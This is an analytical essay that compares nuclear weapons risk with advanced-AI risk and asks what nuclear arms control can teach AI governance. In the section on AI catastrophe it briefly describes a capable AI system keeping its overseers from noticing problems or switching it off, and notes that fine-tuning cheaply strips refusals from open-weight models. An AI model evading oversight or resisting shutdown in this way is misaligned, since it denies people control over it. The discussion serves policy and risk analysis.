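# Nuclear weapons risk and advanced AI risk: how far the comparison holds for cooperation

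## Nuclear risk, AI risk and the habit of comparing them

Nuclear weapons release energy by splitting or fusing atomic nuclei. The United States dropped two on Japanese cities in August 1945, and no state has used one in war since, though nine now have them. Advanced AI means artificial intelligence systems that match or exceed skilled people across most intellectual work, including systems more capable than any now public. Superintelligence would be AI far better than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Both technologies could cause harm on the scale of a civilisation, and researchers have compared them on that basis for at least a decade.

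The comparison spread after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) recounts that leading machine-learning scientists then signed a statement setting the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. It also reports that the UN Secretary-General proposed an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear programmes, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested an AI equivalent of the American regulator of nuclear power plants. The comparison appeals to people worried about AI because rivals who agreed on little else have avoided nuclear war for 81 years, and they would like to borrow whatever made that possible.

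### How a nuclear war could start

*A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) sorts the ways a nuclear war could start into 14 scenarios of two kinds. In one, a government decides to strike first, most likely during a war or a severe crisis. In the other, a government wrongly believes it is under nuclear attack and retaliates. A conventional war between nuclear powers can lead to either. The losing side may use a few nuclear weapons to force a halt, or one side may mistake a strike on its radars for the start of a nuclear attack. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment (2025) therefore treat escalation as two separate dangers, the step from conventional to limited nuclear war and the step from limited to all-out nuclear war.

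False alarms have happened repeatedly. At three in the morning on 9 November 1979, a military aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, with a call reporting that about 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. A second call raised the number to 2,200. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), Brzezinski was one minute from phoning Carter when a third call reported that other warning systems showed nothing. The missiles on the live display had come from software that simulated a Soviet attack. In June 1980, a failed 46-cent chip set off more alarms by replacing zeros with 2s in messages that normally reported "000" missiles.

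Nobody has a solid figure for how likely nuclear war is. Baum and colleagues compiled 60 historical incidents that might have led to nuclear war but declined to estimate a probability, because specialists disagree about how close the incidents came. In one of them, during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American ships dropped depth charges near a Soviet submarine without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. According to some accounts, the captain ordered the torpedo readied and a fellow officer refused; according to others, the crew never came close to firing. Even small yearly risks add up. If the chance of nuclear war were a constant 1 per cent a year (a figure chosen only for illustration), the chance of at least one within a century would be 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent.

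Mutual vulnerability is the main barrier to a deliberate nuclear attack. Each of the large nuclear powers has a second-strike capability, meaning forces that can survive an attack and retaliate, such as missiles on submarines at sea. A government that strikes first can therefore expect its own cities to be destroyed. Preventing an act by threatening harm that outweighs the gain is called deterrence. It works on a government that is considering an attack, but much less on one that thinks missiles are already in the air, and some measures that strengthen deterrence make that second situation more dangerous. For example, forces on high alert are harder to destroy on the ground but easier to launch by mistake. *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), estimates that 2,100 to 2,200 warheads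 were on high alert in January 2026, nearly all of them Russian or American.

### What arms control has done, and its condition in late 2026

Arms control means agreed limits between rivals on weapons or their use. From the early 1970s, a series of treaties between Washington and Moscow capped warheads and the missiles and aircraft that carry them. *After New START* (2026) describes how these treaties also made each side more predictable to the other through data exchanges and verification, the process of checking that the other parties keep an agreement. A separate agreement, the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), has been in force since 1970 and has 191 member states. Its central bargain is that states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and the recognised nuclear powers promise to pursue disarmament.

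The world had about 70,300 warheads in 1986 and about 12,187 at the start of 2026. Sources disagree about how much of that fall the treaties caused. *New START on the Brink* (Liang and Kimball, 2026) credits the bilateral agreements. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) points out that the vast majority of the reduction happened in the 1990s, and that officials who credit recent agreements overstate their effect. Relations also improved in the 1990s, just after the Cold War ended, so it is impossible to separate the effect of the treaties from that of better relations using warhead counts alone.

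Nuclear arms control is now in poor shape. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads. It expired on 5 February 2026, and Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* that Washington had not answered a Russian offer to keep observing the limits informally. In May the five-yearly NPT review conference ended without an agreed document for the third time in a row. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) attributes the final breakdown to divisions over Iran's nuclear programme. The American government wants China in any new treaty, but China replies that its arsenal is far smaller. SIPRI puts it at around 620 warheads, against 4,400 in Russia's military stockpile and 3,700 in America's. China's arsenal is also the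 fastest growing, and researchers at Perry World House, a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, doubt that a model built for two superpowers can be extended to three.

On 19 November 2026 the presidents of the United States, China and Russia met in Shenzhen and reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, with no timetable and no plan for arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, an American group that campaigns for disarmament, objected in its *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that the same governments had made a stronger statement in 2022, and that an existing dialogue among the five recognised nuclear powers had produced nothing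 tangible since 2010. Kimball is right that such statements are easy to make. Still, the three governments agreed on this one when they could not agree on any numerical limit on weapons, and their shared wish to avoid nuclear war has so far outlasted the treaties based on it.

### How advanced AI could cause a catastrophe

Of the several concerns people have about advanced AI, loss of control is the one with no nuclear counterpart, since a warhead has no aims. Developers train a modern AI system by adjusting billions of internal numbers until its outputs score well, then test the result, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. Alignment means making an AI system's aims and behaviour match what its developers or humanity intend. It is difficult because a system can score well for reasons its developers did not want, and this may become apparent only in situations they never tested.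 When a weak system goes wrong, people notice and switch it off. A system better than its overseers at planning, persuasion and computer security might prevent them from noticing the problem or switching it off.

The strongest models of late 2026 already work as agents, carrying out long tasks on computers with little supervision, and they do a growing share of the research behind their successors. In the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Kimball quotes a July warning from leading technologists that AI companies might be close to automating that research altogether, which could carry development "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". The worry is partly about speed, because if each generation of systems builds the next in weeks, people have less time to understand each one.

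People can misuse an AI system even if it is aligned. Klyman and Piliero note that a system that helps scientists synthesise new drugs could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. Developers train their models to refuse such requests, but further training on the right data removes the refusals cheaply. This matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can download, copy and change their trained parameters, and the developer cannot recall them.

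AI could also lead to war between states, including nuclear war. In February 2026 the Federation of American Scientists, founded in 1945 by veterans of the atomic bomb project, gathered more than 60 specialists to discuss both technologies. Its *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) describes how AI that finds hidden missiles or submarines would weaken a country's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. A government that expects to lose its weapons has a reason to use them early. Participants also worried that AI could speed up a crisis, when slow human channels would give leaders time to back down.

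The remaining danger is concentration of power, which requires no accident and perhaps no violence. Rulers have always depended on other people, such as soldiers and taxpayers, who can refuse to cooperate. AI systems that did these people's work would remove much of that check. A government, a company or a small faction that controlled the best systems might then hold power that no election, strike or mutiny could take away. Progress on alignment would not remove this danger and could make it worse, because the AI may be doing exactly what its owners intend.

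Participants at the February meeting said that the catastrophe nuclear weapons can cause is certain and fairly well understood, while the risks of AI are uncertain and still changing. This seems correct about consequences but less so about likelihood, because nuclear specialists are also guessing how likely a catastrophe is.

### The problem the two risks share

When someone near the front of a seated concert stands up to see better, the people behind have to stand too. Soon the whole audience is standing, less comfortable and with the same view as before, but anyone who sits down alone sees only backs. This is a collective action problem, in which each party does better by not cooperating, or fears to cooperate alone, though all would gain if all cooperated.

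Some rivals would keep competing even if everyone else stopped, because that would give them an advantage, and only an outside enforcer can restrain them. Others would gladly stop if they could be sure that the rest were about to, so a believable signal is enough for them. Much of the argument about nuclear weapons, and now about AI, depends on which kind of rival one faces. A state that adds warheads may want superiority or may simply be afraid of falling behind, and the two motives look alike from outside. An AI company that pauses to test a model gives up customers and perhaps its lead, and a government that orders the pause has to worry about governments that do not.

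### What researchers have drawn from the comparison

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use the nuclear record to draw lessons for AI. Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, searched academic indexes, a preprint server and the open web for English-language work that paired nuclear terms with "artificial intelligence", and then followed up reference lists. A work qualified if its main aim was to improve understanding of AI risk or governance and it explicitly drew on the nuclear domain. Hatz excluded works that engaged only superficially with a nuclear case or theory, that recommended nothing for AI, or that argued only for extending existing agreements to particular uses such as AI weapons. These rules are sensible for a survey of lessons, but they exclude any author who studied the nuclear record and found nothing to recommend, so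 the 43 works cannot show how many researchers consider the comparison sound.

Hatz sorts the works by the problem they address:

- Early development and governance. These authors study the years around 1938 to 1951, from the discovery of fission to the first failed attempts at international control. Toby Ord, for example, notes that Soviet spies got inside the American bomb project, and infers that no AI developer should count on a long secret lead in which to do its safety work at the end.
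- International security and strategy. Stafford and colleagues combined a model of an arms race with one of a patent race. They found that investment in safety can raise the overall risk, by encouraging rivals to deploy immature systems sooner.
- International institutions and agreements. The "IAEA for AI" belongs here, and most authors who discuss it dwell on its limits: the agency has had trouble enforcing its own rules, and software is harder to watch than uranium. Several turn instead to compute, the processing power, supplied by specialised chips, used to train and run AI systems.
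- Domestic safety regulation. The model here is the nuclear power station. A developer would have to show in advance that certain risks stay below a set threshold, and to report accidents and near-misses.

Hatz finds the last group the most optimistic. This is probably partly because its proposals are the only ones a government could adopt without a rival's consent.

Defenders of the comparison cite the scale of possible harm, the mix of civil and military uses, the origin of both technologies in scientific breakthroughs, and their strategic importance. But the two technologies also differ substantially. AI is software, it changes faster, and private companies lead its development. Klyman and Piliero count 51 notable machine-learning models built by firms in 2023 and two built by governments. A nuclear power programme can also operate without making bomb-grade uranium, while there is no separate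 step that turns a helpful AI model into a harmful one. And AI has had no event like Hiroshima to persuade everyone of the danger at once. Klyman and Piliero conclude that the differences matter more than the similarities. They list arms races among the similarities, but the scholars in Hatz's review tend to reject that label for AI competition as a whole, because AI has uses across the entire economy.

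Hatz replies to the critics that an analogy can be useful without being a close match, and the review identifies three such uses. First, decades of nuclear strategy produced exact terms for concepts such as deterrence and stability, and a writer who tries to apply them to AI has to spell out where they fail. Second, nuclear history offers cautionary lessons. The Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, failed in part because the Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to lock in American dominance, and an AI plan that froze one country's lead could expect the same reception. The differences between the two technologies are also instructive. Inspectors can account for uranium because it is physical and hard to produce. Asking why the same method fails for software leads to chips, an ingredient of AI that does have those properties. Third, the analogy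 can widen the range of policies that people are willing to discuss, since serious statesmen once considered handing the bomb to an international body.

These uses are not equally strong. Readers can check a cautionary lesson against the reasons for the original failure. Past proposals can widen the range of ideas people consider, but they show only that somebody once took an idea seriously, not that it would work, and the boldest nuclear proposals were never tried. Borrowed concepts can mislead, because a phrase like "arms race" implies assumptions that may not hold for AI.

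A deeper limit, which Hatz takes from Zaidi and Dafoe, is that the nuclear age is a single case. Nobody can rerun the years since 1945 without deterrence, or without treaties, to see which of them kept the peace and how much was luck. The record is also bound to look reassuring, because few historians would have survived a full-scale nuclear war to record it. The relevant part of the analogy keeps changing, too. Earlier works in the review drew mostly on the 1940s and newer ones on treaties and inspectorates, and Hatz suggests that the best comparison may now change faster than scholars can publish.

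Hatz sorts the nuclear record into four areas by the kind of problem it might help with, but the purpose of the cooperation also matters. A year without nuclear war leaves the world much as it was the year before, and rivals can want that even if they agree on nothing else. A good long-term future alongside advanced AI would be a different world, which people would have to agree on and build. How much can eight decades of cooperating to prevent nuclear war teach us about cooperating to build that future?

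## Keeping the present world or making a different one

The main reason to expect nuclear experience to carry over badly to AI concerns what happens if people do nothing. The argument has four steps:

1. Nuclear war needs someone to start it. If nobody launches a weapon, tomorrow will resemble today.
2. AI development goes on by default. Very powerful systems will arrive unless someone changes course.
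3. Even a good outcome with advanced AI would change work, the distribution of power and who makes decisions.
4. Avoiding nuclear war therefore takes a shared omission, in which rivals all refrain from one act. A good future with AI takes a shared undertaking, in which they agree on a new arrangement and build it.

According to this argument, 81 years without nuclear war are good evidence that rivals can jointly refrain from doing something, but poor evidence that they can build something together. However, each of the argument's four steps needs some correction, and the corrections affect what we can learn from the nuclear record.

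### Ordinary incentives

Nuclear weapons and superintelligence differ in what people have reason to do on an ordinary day. The first two steps appear to contrast acting with not acting, but both cases depend on restraint. There is no nuclear war if nobody launches a weapon, and no superintelligence if nobody builds it. In either case, one defector is enough to make that restraint fail.

In ordinary circumstances, no government gains by starting a nuclear war. Matthew Bunn, who works on nuclear policy at Harvard, argues in *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (2026) that deterrence makes it hard to imagine a rational decision to start one. AI engineers, by contrast, routinely work to make the next system more capable, and their employers earn more if they succeed.

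In *Isn't the danger from smarter-than-human AI a distraction from other issues?*, on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares point out that no private companies are scrambling to build larger nuclear weapons. They compare AI development to a world where nuclear power plants earn more the more they enrich their uranium, until at some unknown level of enrichment they explode and ignite the atmosphere, and where half a dozen companies are enriching as fast as they can. Many researchers doubt that AI has such a threshold, but the point about incentives doesn't depend on one, because each improvement earns money for the company that makes it whether or not a later improvement proves dangerous.

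Advanced AI takes enormous data centres and some of the most complicated factories in the world, but the work continues "by default" in the sense that nobody has to reach a joint decision for it to go on. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre describes companies that want the revenue from automating human labour and governments that fear a rival's military advantage. He also argues that superintelligence is far from inevitable, because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips and governments could control them. But restraint by one country would not achieve much. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that the nearest Chinese company might catch up around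 six months into an American pause.

Keeping nuclear peace also takes continual work. Officers have to guard the weapons and check the warning systems, and diplomats have to keep disputes from becoming crises. Bunn divides the path to nuclear use into peace, crisis, conflict and use, and recommends action at every stage, because any militarised crisis between nuclear-armed states is dangerous. In 2025 India and Pakistan fought the first large-scale air, missile and drone battle between nuclear-armed states. New technology can also raise the risk even if a government's nuclear policy stays the same. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, argue that current AI systems could make nuclear war more likely, for example by flooding leaders with information during a crisis.

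Nuclear rivals have to work hard to maintain their shared restraint from using the weapons. Cooperation is still easier than in the AI case because they don't need to negotiate the goal, whereas rivals who wanted a good future with AI would have to agree on what counts as one.

### A ban on superintelligence

The simplest way to make the AI problem resemble the nuclear one is to agree not to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues have drafted an agreement that would postpone superintelligence until developers could build it safely, which might take decades, while leaving today's AI applications in use. The United States and China would lead it, and every other country would eventually have to take part. As with nuclear weapons, countries would be agreeing not to do something, so two governments with opposite ideas of a good society could sign without discussing what superintelligence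 should be for.

Refraining from building more advanced AI would, however, require continuous controls. Missiles stay in their silos if nobody touches them, but AI would keep improving unless governments stopped developers both from training systems on more chips and from finding algorithms that got more out of the chips they had. The agreement would therefore have to control chips and restrict research for as long as it lasted, and each side would separately need a way to check on the other. Nuclear non-proliferation is a precedent for standing controls, but the NPT places the most demands on states without nuclear weapons, while an AI ban would place the most on the leading countries and companies. A ban would also change the present world by putting a field of science under government supervision.

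The ban's advocates also see it as temporary. Scher and colleagues want it to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. They suggest it might be lifted once alignment researchers have years of successes behind them and agree on which methods work, governments have strong controls on misuse, and a globally monitored AI project exists. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) compares a halt with three other paths and rates it best on loss of control. However, the paper lists "not a complete strategy" among the halt's drawbacks and gives it only a middling rating on the danger that the world gets stuck with harmful values or a lasting authoritarian regime.

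Aguirre proposes something closer to a lasting arrangement, in which developers build powerful tools but not systems that combine all three of high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence. People might later decide to build more independent systems, but Aguirre wants humanity as a whole to make that decision deliberately. The tools alone would be disruptive enough to need new regulation and new ways of spreading the benefits.

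A temporary ban, then, postpones the shared undertaking without removing the need for one. That could still be very valuable. It is probably the AI policy that nuclear experience can help with most, because the parties could agree to it before they agreed on what future they wanted. Under a permanent ban, cooperation would again consist entirely of not doing something, but the ban would have to survive every advance that made superintelligence cheaper to build. Scher and colleagues concede that such advances would weaken even their temporary ban.

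### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor deny that the change in step 3 will be as large or as sudden as the argument implies. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform the world because an invention has no effect on the economy until somebody turns it into a product and organisations adapt to it. Each stage limits how fast change can happen, and a more capable AI model does not remove the limits at the later stages. For example, a hospital with an excellent diagnostic system still has to retrain its staff and satisfy its regulator.

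Narayanan and Kapoor regard superintelligence, as usually conceived, as incoherent. They expect people and organisations to remain in control of advanced AI, and more and more human work to consist of supervising it. They think society should prepare for catastrophes mainly by becoming more resilient, so that it can absorb shocks nobody predicted, and that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology. If they are right, people can adapt as they have before, through many separate decisions by employers, courts and voters, without having to agree on a different world.

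In a follow-up essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they write that people who expect superintelligence often ask them what the world will look like in 2027, and that they answer "pretty much like the world in 2025". They add that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. Their later work puts more weight on change. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 talk to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan said that the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, for example because AI systems begin to improve themselves, and that future jobs will be radically different. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan wrote in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) that adapting to advanced AI "will require dramatic institutional change", though they still expect human organisations to set the pace.

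These statements are compatible with the original essay, which was mostly about control and speed, but they concede much of step 3. The forum post *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* similarly objects that the view seems to imply systems able to replace people in much of human endeavour within a few decades, and that "normal" is the wrong word for such a future. Other critics expect much faster change. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes both that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control it safely without aligning it. This disagreement greatly affects how long people have to prepare, but has less bearing on whether the world would end up a different one. Narayanan and Kapoor decline to predict what comes after the world they describe.

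The electricity comparison is a more serious problem for step 4. Electricity transformed the world without governments having to agree on it at a conference, so a transformation can happen without a shared undertaking and people can still be glad of the result. The argument holds only if there is some reason to think that the same piecemeal adaptation would fail with AI.

### Gradual disempowerment

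*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) offers such a reason. It describes how people could gradually lose control of their civilisation even if every AI system did roughly what its owner wanted and nobody plotted anything. Most other accounts of AI catastrophe involve a sudden event, such as an AI system seizing control.

Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that economies, governments and cultures serve people tolerably well for two reasons. People steer them openly, by voting or by choosing what to buy, and these institutions cannot run without people. They think the second reason is more important and easier to overlook, because it has always held. In the United States, wages and other payments for labour have made up around 60 per cent of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. Most people have money because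 companies need their work, and that money gives companies a reason to make what people want.

AI that did the work better and more cheaply would break this connection. A company that insisted on human oversight of every decision would lose business to one that did not. Strikes would give workers less leverage, and consumers would have less to spend. States extended education and political rights partly because they depended on their citizens, and a state funded by taxes on AI companies would have much less reason to listen to its citizens. Culture has had a similar safeguard, since an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them. But an ideology that AI systems could spread and maintain would not need healthy human followers.

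Kulveit and colleagues argue that these changes would reinforce one another. People might try to use the state to protect their jobs. But the companies that profited from AI could spend part of their growing wealth on influencing the state and public opinion, which would make it harder for people to resist as their need to do so grew.

In the milder of two outcomes that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people stay comfortable, perhaps through shares or a basic income, but have less and less say over where the economy goes. They compare this to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which in some ways are more vibrant than ever but have little influence over the states around them. In the worse outcome, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until some people cannot afford necessities.

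Business as usual means that the present political and economic order continues without a deliberate change to its basic institutions. Nuclear deterrence is meant to protect business as usual, whereas in a gradual loss of control to AI, business as usual causes the harm. It would be hard even to define what everyone should agree not to do, because the process consists of many small decisions, such as a company's decision to replace a clerk, that are mostly legal and sensible for those who make them. *Today's AI Threat*, from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), likens the danger from AI to the slow cold of a nuclear winter rather than to the immediate effects of an attack. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) likewise separates decisive catastrophes from ones that accumulate. Its definition of existential risk covers both human extinction and an unrecoverable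 decline in humanity's potential to thrive, so a slow loss of control can qualify.

Kulveit and colleagues explain the pressures well but do not measure them. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that scenarios of this type assume uninterrupted AI progress. People would also keep their votes, and for some years their bargaining power, after the trend became visible. Falling wages are easy to notice, and angry voters have forced governments to redistribute income before. The milder outcome, in which people have good incomes but little say over the economy, might not strike everyone as a catastrophe, since some people already live that way.

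However, step 4 holds even if disempowerment is unlikely, as long as there is a serious chance that separate decisions add up to something nobody would choose. Kulveit and colleagues make a good case that there is. They also say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing disempowerment, and that aligning individual AI systems would not be enough.

### The risk of staying where we are

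Nuclear weapons make it unsafe to remain in the present world, though the argument so far has treated it as safe. The online reference entry *State vs. step risk* explains a distinction that it traces to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A state risk comes from being in a certain condition and adds up over time, like the risk of an asteroid strike. A step risk comes from moving from one condition to another and does not generally depend on how long the move takes.

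Living with nuclear weapons is a state risk. If the chance of nuclear war is h every year, independent of other years, the chance of getting through T years without one is (1 − h)^T. At the illustrative 1 per cent used earlier, the chance of getting through 80 years is about 45 per cent.

The move to a world with advanced AI looks more like a step risk. If it carries a one-time risk p of catastrophe, followed by a yearly risk h, the chance of surviving the move and the next T years is (1 − p)(1 − h)^T. With p at 10 per cent and h at 0.01 per cent, again as an illustration, the chance over 80 years is 0.9 × 0.9999^80, or about 89 per cent. Taking a large one-time risk can therefore be safer than living with a small yearly one, provided that the yearly risk falls afterwards. If it stayed at 1 per cent, the chance of survival would be about 40 per cent, lower than without the move.

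Published estimates of the yearly risk of nuclear war are mostly below 1 per cent. The American government's public estimates during the Cold War fell from 10 per cent a year at the start to between 0.5 and 2 per cent in the 1960s and 1970s, and 0.1 per cent in the 1980s. After Russia invaded Ukraine, a team of experienced forecasters recruited by the forecasting platform Metaculus put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war beginning in 2022 at 0.35 per cent (Metaculus, *Russia-Ukraine Conflict*). Open Nuclear Network (2024) asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate geopolitical predictions, how likely it was that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median answer was 5 per cent among the experts, 1 per cent among the superforecasters and 10 per cent among a sample of the American public.

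The table converts the 2045 forecasts into constant yearly rates over 20 years, then applies every rate to an 80-year period.

| Where the figure comes from | Event | Chance per year | Chance of 80 years without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration above | Nuclear war | 1% | 45% |
| Open Nuclear Network, American public | At least 10 million deaths | 0.53% | 66% |
| Metaculus | Full-scale nuclear war | 0.35% | 76% |
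| Open Nuclear Network, experts | At least 10 million deaths | 0.26% | 81% |
| Open Nuclear Network, superforecasters | At least 10 million deaths | 0.05% | 96% |

The illustrative AI transition, with an 89 per cent chance of being survived, is safer than keeping the present world if the experts' estimate of nuclear risk is right, but more dangerous if the superforecasters' estimate is. The two options are equally safe at a yearly nuclear risk of about 0.14 per cent. Nobody knows the true risk well enough to say whether it is above or below that level.

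The record since 1945 is limited evidence about the annual risk of nuclear war. If the risk were 1 per cent a year, the chance of 81 years without nuclear war would be about 44 per cent, so the actual record would not be very surprising. At 10 per cent a year, the chance would be about 1 in 5,000, so a sustained risk that high is hard to believe, even allowing for survivorship bias.

A constant rate is also a simplification, because much of the danger comes in crises. Bunn notes that President Kennedy guessed the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at one in three. If he was right, the crisis carried as much risk as 40 years at 1 per cent. Bunn also reports that in 2022 American agencies put the chance of Russia using nuclear weapons at 50 per cent if Ukraine's counteroffensive threatened Crimea. The background risk may also be rising. SIPRI's director told reporters that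 nuclear dangers were growing even though the number of weapons had fallen (AFP, *World facing increased nuclear risk, researchers warn*, 2026).

A more serious problem with the comparison is that the outcomes may differ greatly in severity. A nuclear war that killed 10 million people would be among the worst events in history, but it would not be extinction. Michael Nielsen, a scientist who writes about technology, notes in *ASI existential risk* (2025) that researchers dispute whether even a major nuclear exchange could destroy humanity. Forecasters therefore have to treat nuclear catastrophe and nuclear extinction separately. The tournament behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk* asked 169 people about both in 2022. The 10 per cent in the AI illustration, by contrast, could stand for extinction or a permanent loss of control.

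Suppose, again only for illustration, that one large nuclear war in ten would lead to extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovered. The experts' figure of 0.26 per cent a year would then imply a 0.026 per cent annual chance of such an outcome. The chance of avoiding it for 80 years would be about 98 per cent, compared with 89 per cent for the AI passage, which would offer better odds only after about 660 years. So someone who cares mainly about humanity's survival has little reason to hurry into a dangerous transition to escape nuclear risk, though the reason is stronger for someone who gives great weight to the deaths in a nuclear war that humanity survives.

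The same arithmetic gives a rough test for delay. If the yearly nuclear risk is 0.26 per cent and the transition to advanced AI carries a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, a year's delay is worthwhile if the extra preparation lowers the AI risk by about a quarter of a percentage point. A 30-year halt would have to lower the AI risk to below about 2.7 per cent to be worthwhile. These figures treat a large nuclear war as being as bad as an AI catastrophe. If it is less bad, the required improvement is much smaller. The test also ignores the good that AI could do in the meantime, such as curing diseases. Still, it is not very demanding if researchers can make steady progress on alignment.

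### Existential security

The forum post *What is existential security* quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*, which defines existential security as "a place where existential risk is low and stays low". Keeping the risk low is the harder part. If humanity cut existential risk to 1 per cent a century and kept it there, it would last another 100 centuries on average, only about 5 per cent as long as it has survived so far. If it instead reduced the risk by a tenth each century, to 0.9 per cent, then 0.81 per cent and so on, it would have a better than 90 per cent chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe.

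The two cases differ because each century in the first adds as much risk as the last, while the risks in the second add up to a finite total. Ord compares this total to a budget that humanity has to spread over its entire future. The forum post adds that an extremely small constant risk would also keep the total low, if the future has an end. A risk of one in 100 trillion a year adds up to about 1 per cent over a trillion years.

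Ord divides the work of reducing existential risk into preserving humanity's potential, by getting out of immediate danger, and protecting it, by setting up lasting safeguards. The second part would involve major changes to norms and institutions. This division resembles the one between an omission and an undertaking, but it applies to both nuclear weapons and AI. Deterrence and crisis diplomacy belong to the first part, but they give no reason to expect the yearly risk of nuclear war to keep falling, and it could easily rise if more states acquired nuclear weapons. Managing nuclear risk over several centuries therefore also requires a different world from the present one, as some people concluded in 1945 when they called for a world government.

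The two risks therefore differ mainly in timing. Rivals have managed nuclear weapons for 81 years without agreeing on a better world, and they may manage for some decades more. AI, however, keeps changing while they wait. Ord's plan puts safety first and leaves the choice of an ideal future to a long period of reflection afterwards. That order suits nuclear weapons fairly well, but it suits AI only if people can prevent the important choices from being made by default in the meantime, which is part of the appeal of a ban.

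### Whether the passage happens once

The formula with p in it assumes that humanity goes through the AI transition once and then faces a low yearly risk. The invention of nuclear weapons is a reason to be cautious about this assumption, because it was also a one-time step, and it left a lasting risk that has risen and fallen with politics ever since.

Nielsen expects AI to leave something similar behind. Nielsen sees the basic danger as the power that superintelligence would confer, whether or not people controlled it. A deep understanding of nature produces useful and harmful knowledge together. Quantum mechanics, for example, helped lead to semiconductors and much of modern medicine, but also to the bomb. Superintelligence would speed up discovery and might turn up what Nielsen calls a "recipe for ruin", a cheap, easily made technology that could end humanity. Nobody knows of one yet,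 but Nielsen's candidates include mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms made of mirror-image molecules that immune systems might fail to recognise. Aligning one company's AI would not stop another developer from building a system that helped anyone who asked.

If Nielsen is right, the world would face a series of steps, one for each new kind of system and each dangerous discovery, and small risks would accumulate. With a 2 per cent risk at each step, the chance of surviving ten steps is about 82 per cent, and the chance of surviving 100 is about 13 per cent. Gradual disempowerment does not fit the idea of a single passage either, because it would not arrive at any one moment. The risk grows as economies and governments come to depend less on people.

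There are also reasons for optimism. AI that could discover new dangers could also help people defend against them, and Ord suggests that the stock of new dangerous technologies may be limited. Nielsen accepts that societies have dealt with thousands of innovations by fixing problems as they arose, and doubts mainly that institutions can keep up with superintelligence. Whether they can is hard to judge in advance, but Nielsen's doubt suggests that whether the passage happens only once depends less on the technology than on what people set up to handle it. If any capable developer could build a superintelligence and do as it liked, the 10 per cent risk in the illustration would return with each one. Lowering the risk to 0.01 per cent afterwards would require institutions that could deal with each new system, and those do not exist yet. A ban that lapsed after 30 years without producing them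 would leave most of the danger still ahead.

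## Why many in 1945 thought the bomb also required a different world

In 1945 many well-informed people said that the world as it was could not safely contain the atomic bomb, and that people would have to build a different world. Some researchers now say the same about AI. *Atom Bomb* (1945), which the American weekly The Nation published twelve days after Hiroshima, had the subtitle "One World or None". If this view of the bomb was right, preventing nuclear war was also a shared undertaking, and the contrast with AI is much weaker than it seems. People who now say the same about AI may be repeating a mistake if the 1945 view was wrong.

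### The case for world government

Albert Einstein thought war was inevitable sooner or later as long as sovereign states kept their own armed forces, and that the bomb made war much worse. "The release of atomic energy has not created a new problem," he said in a late 1945 interview quoted in Teaching Social Studies' *Einstein’s Postwar Campaign to Save the World from Nuclear Destruction*. He guessed that atomic weapons could kill two-thirds of humanity, though enough people would survive to start again. According to Time's *Einstein on Politics*, he wanted the United States to found a world government with the Soviet Union and Britain and give it the secret of the bomb.

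Einstein thought every government was evil to some extent, and expected the same of a world government, but he thought another war would be far worse. In a 1947 article, excerpted in The Dish's *Einstein Writes* (2008), he accepted that a world government might face civil war, since he would not let members leave. He was sure that countries would eventually either agree to a world government or have one imposed on them by the winner of the next world war.

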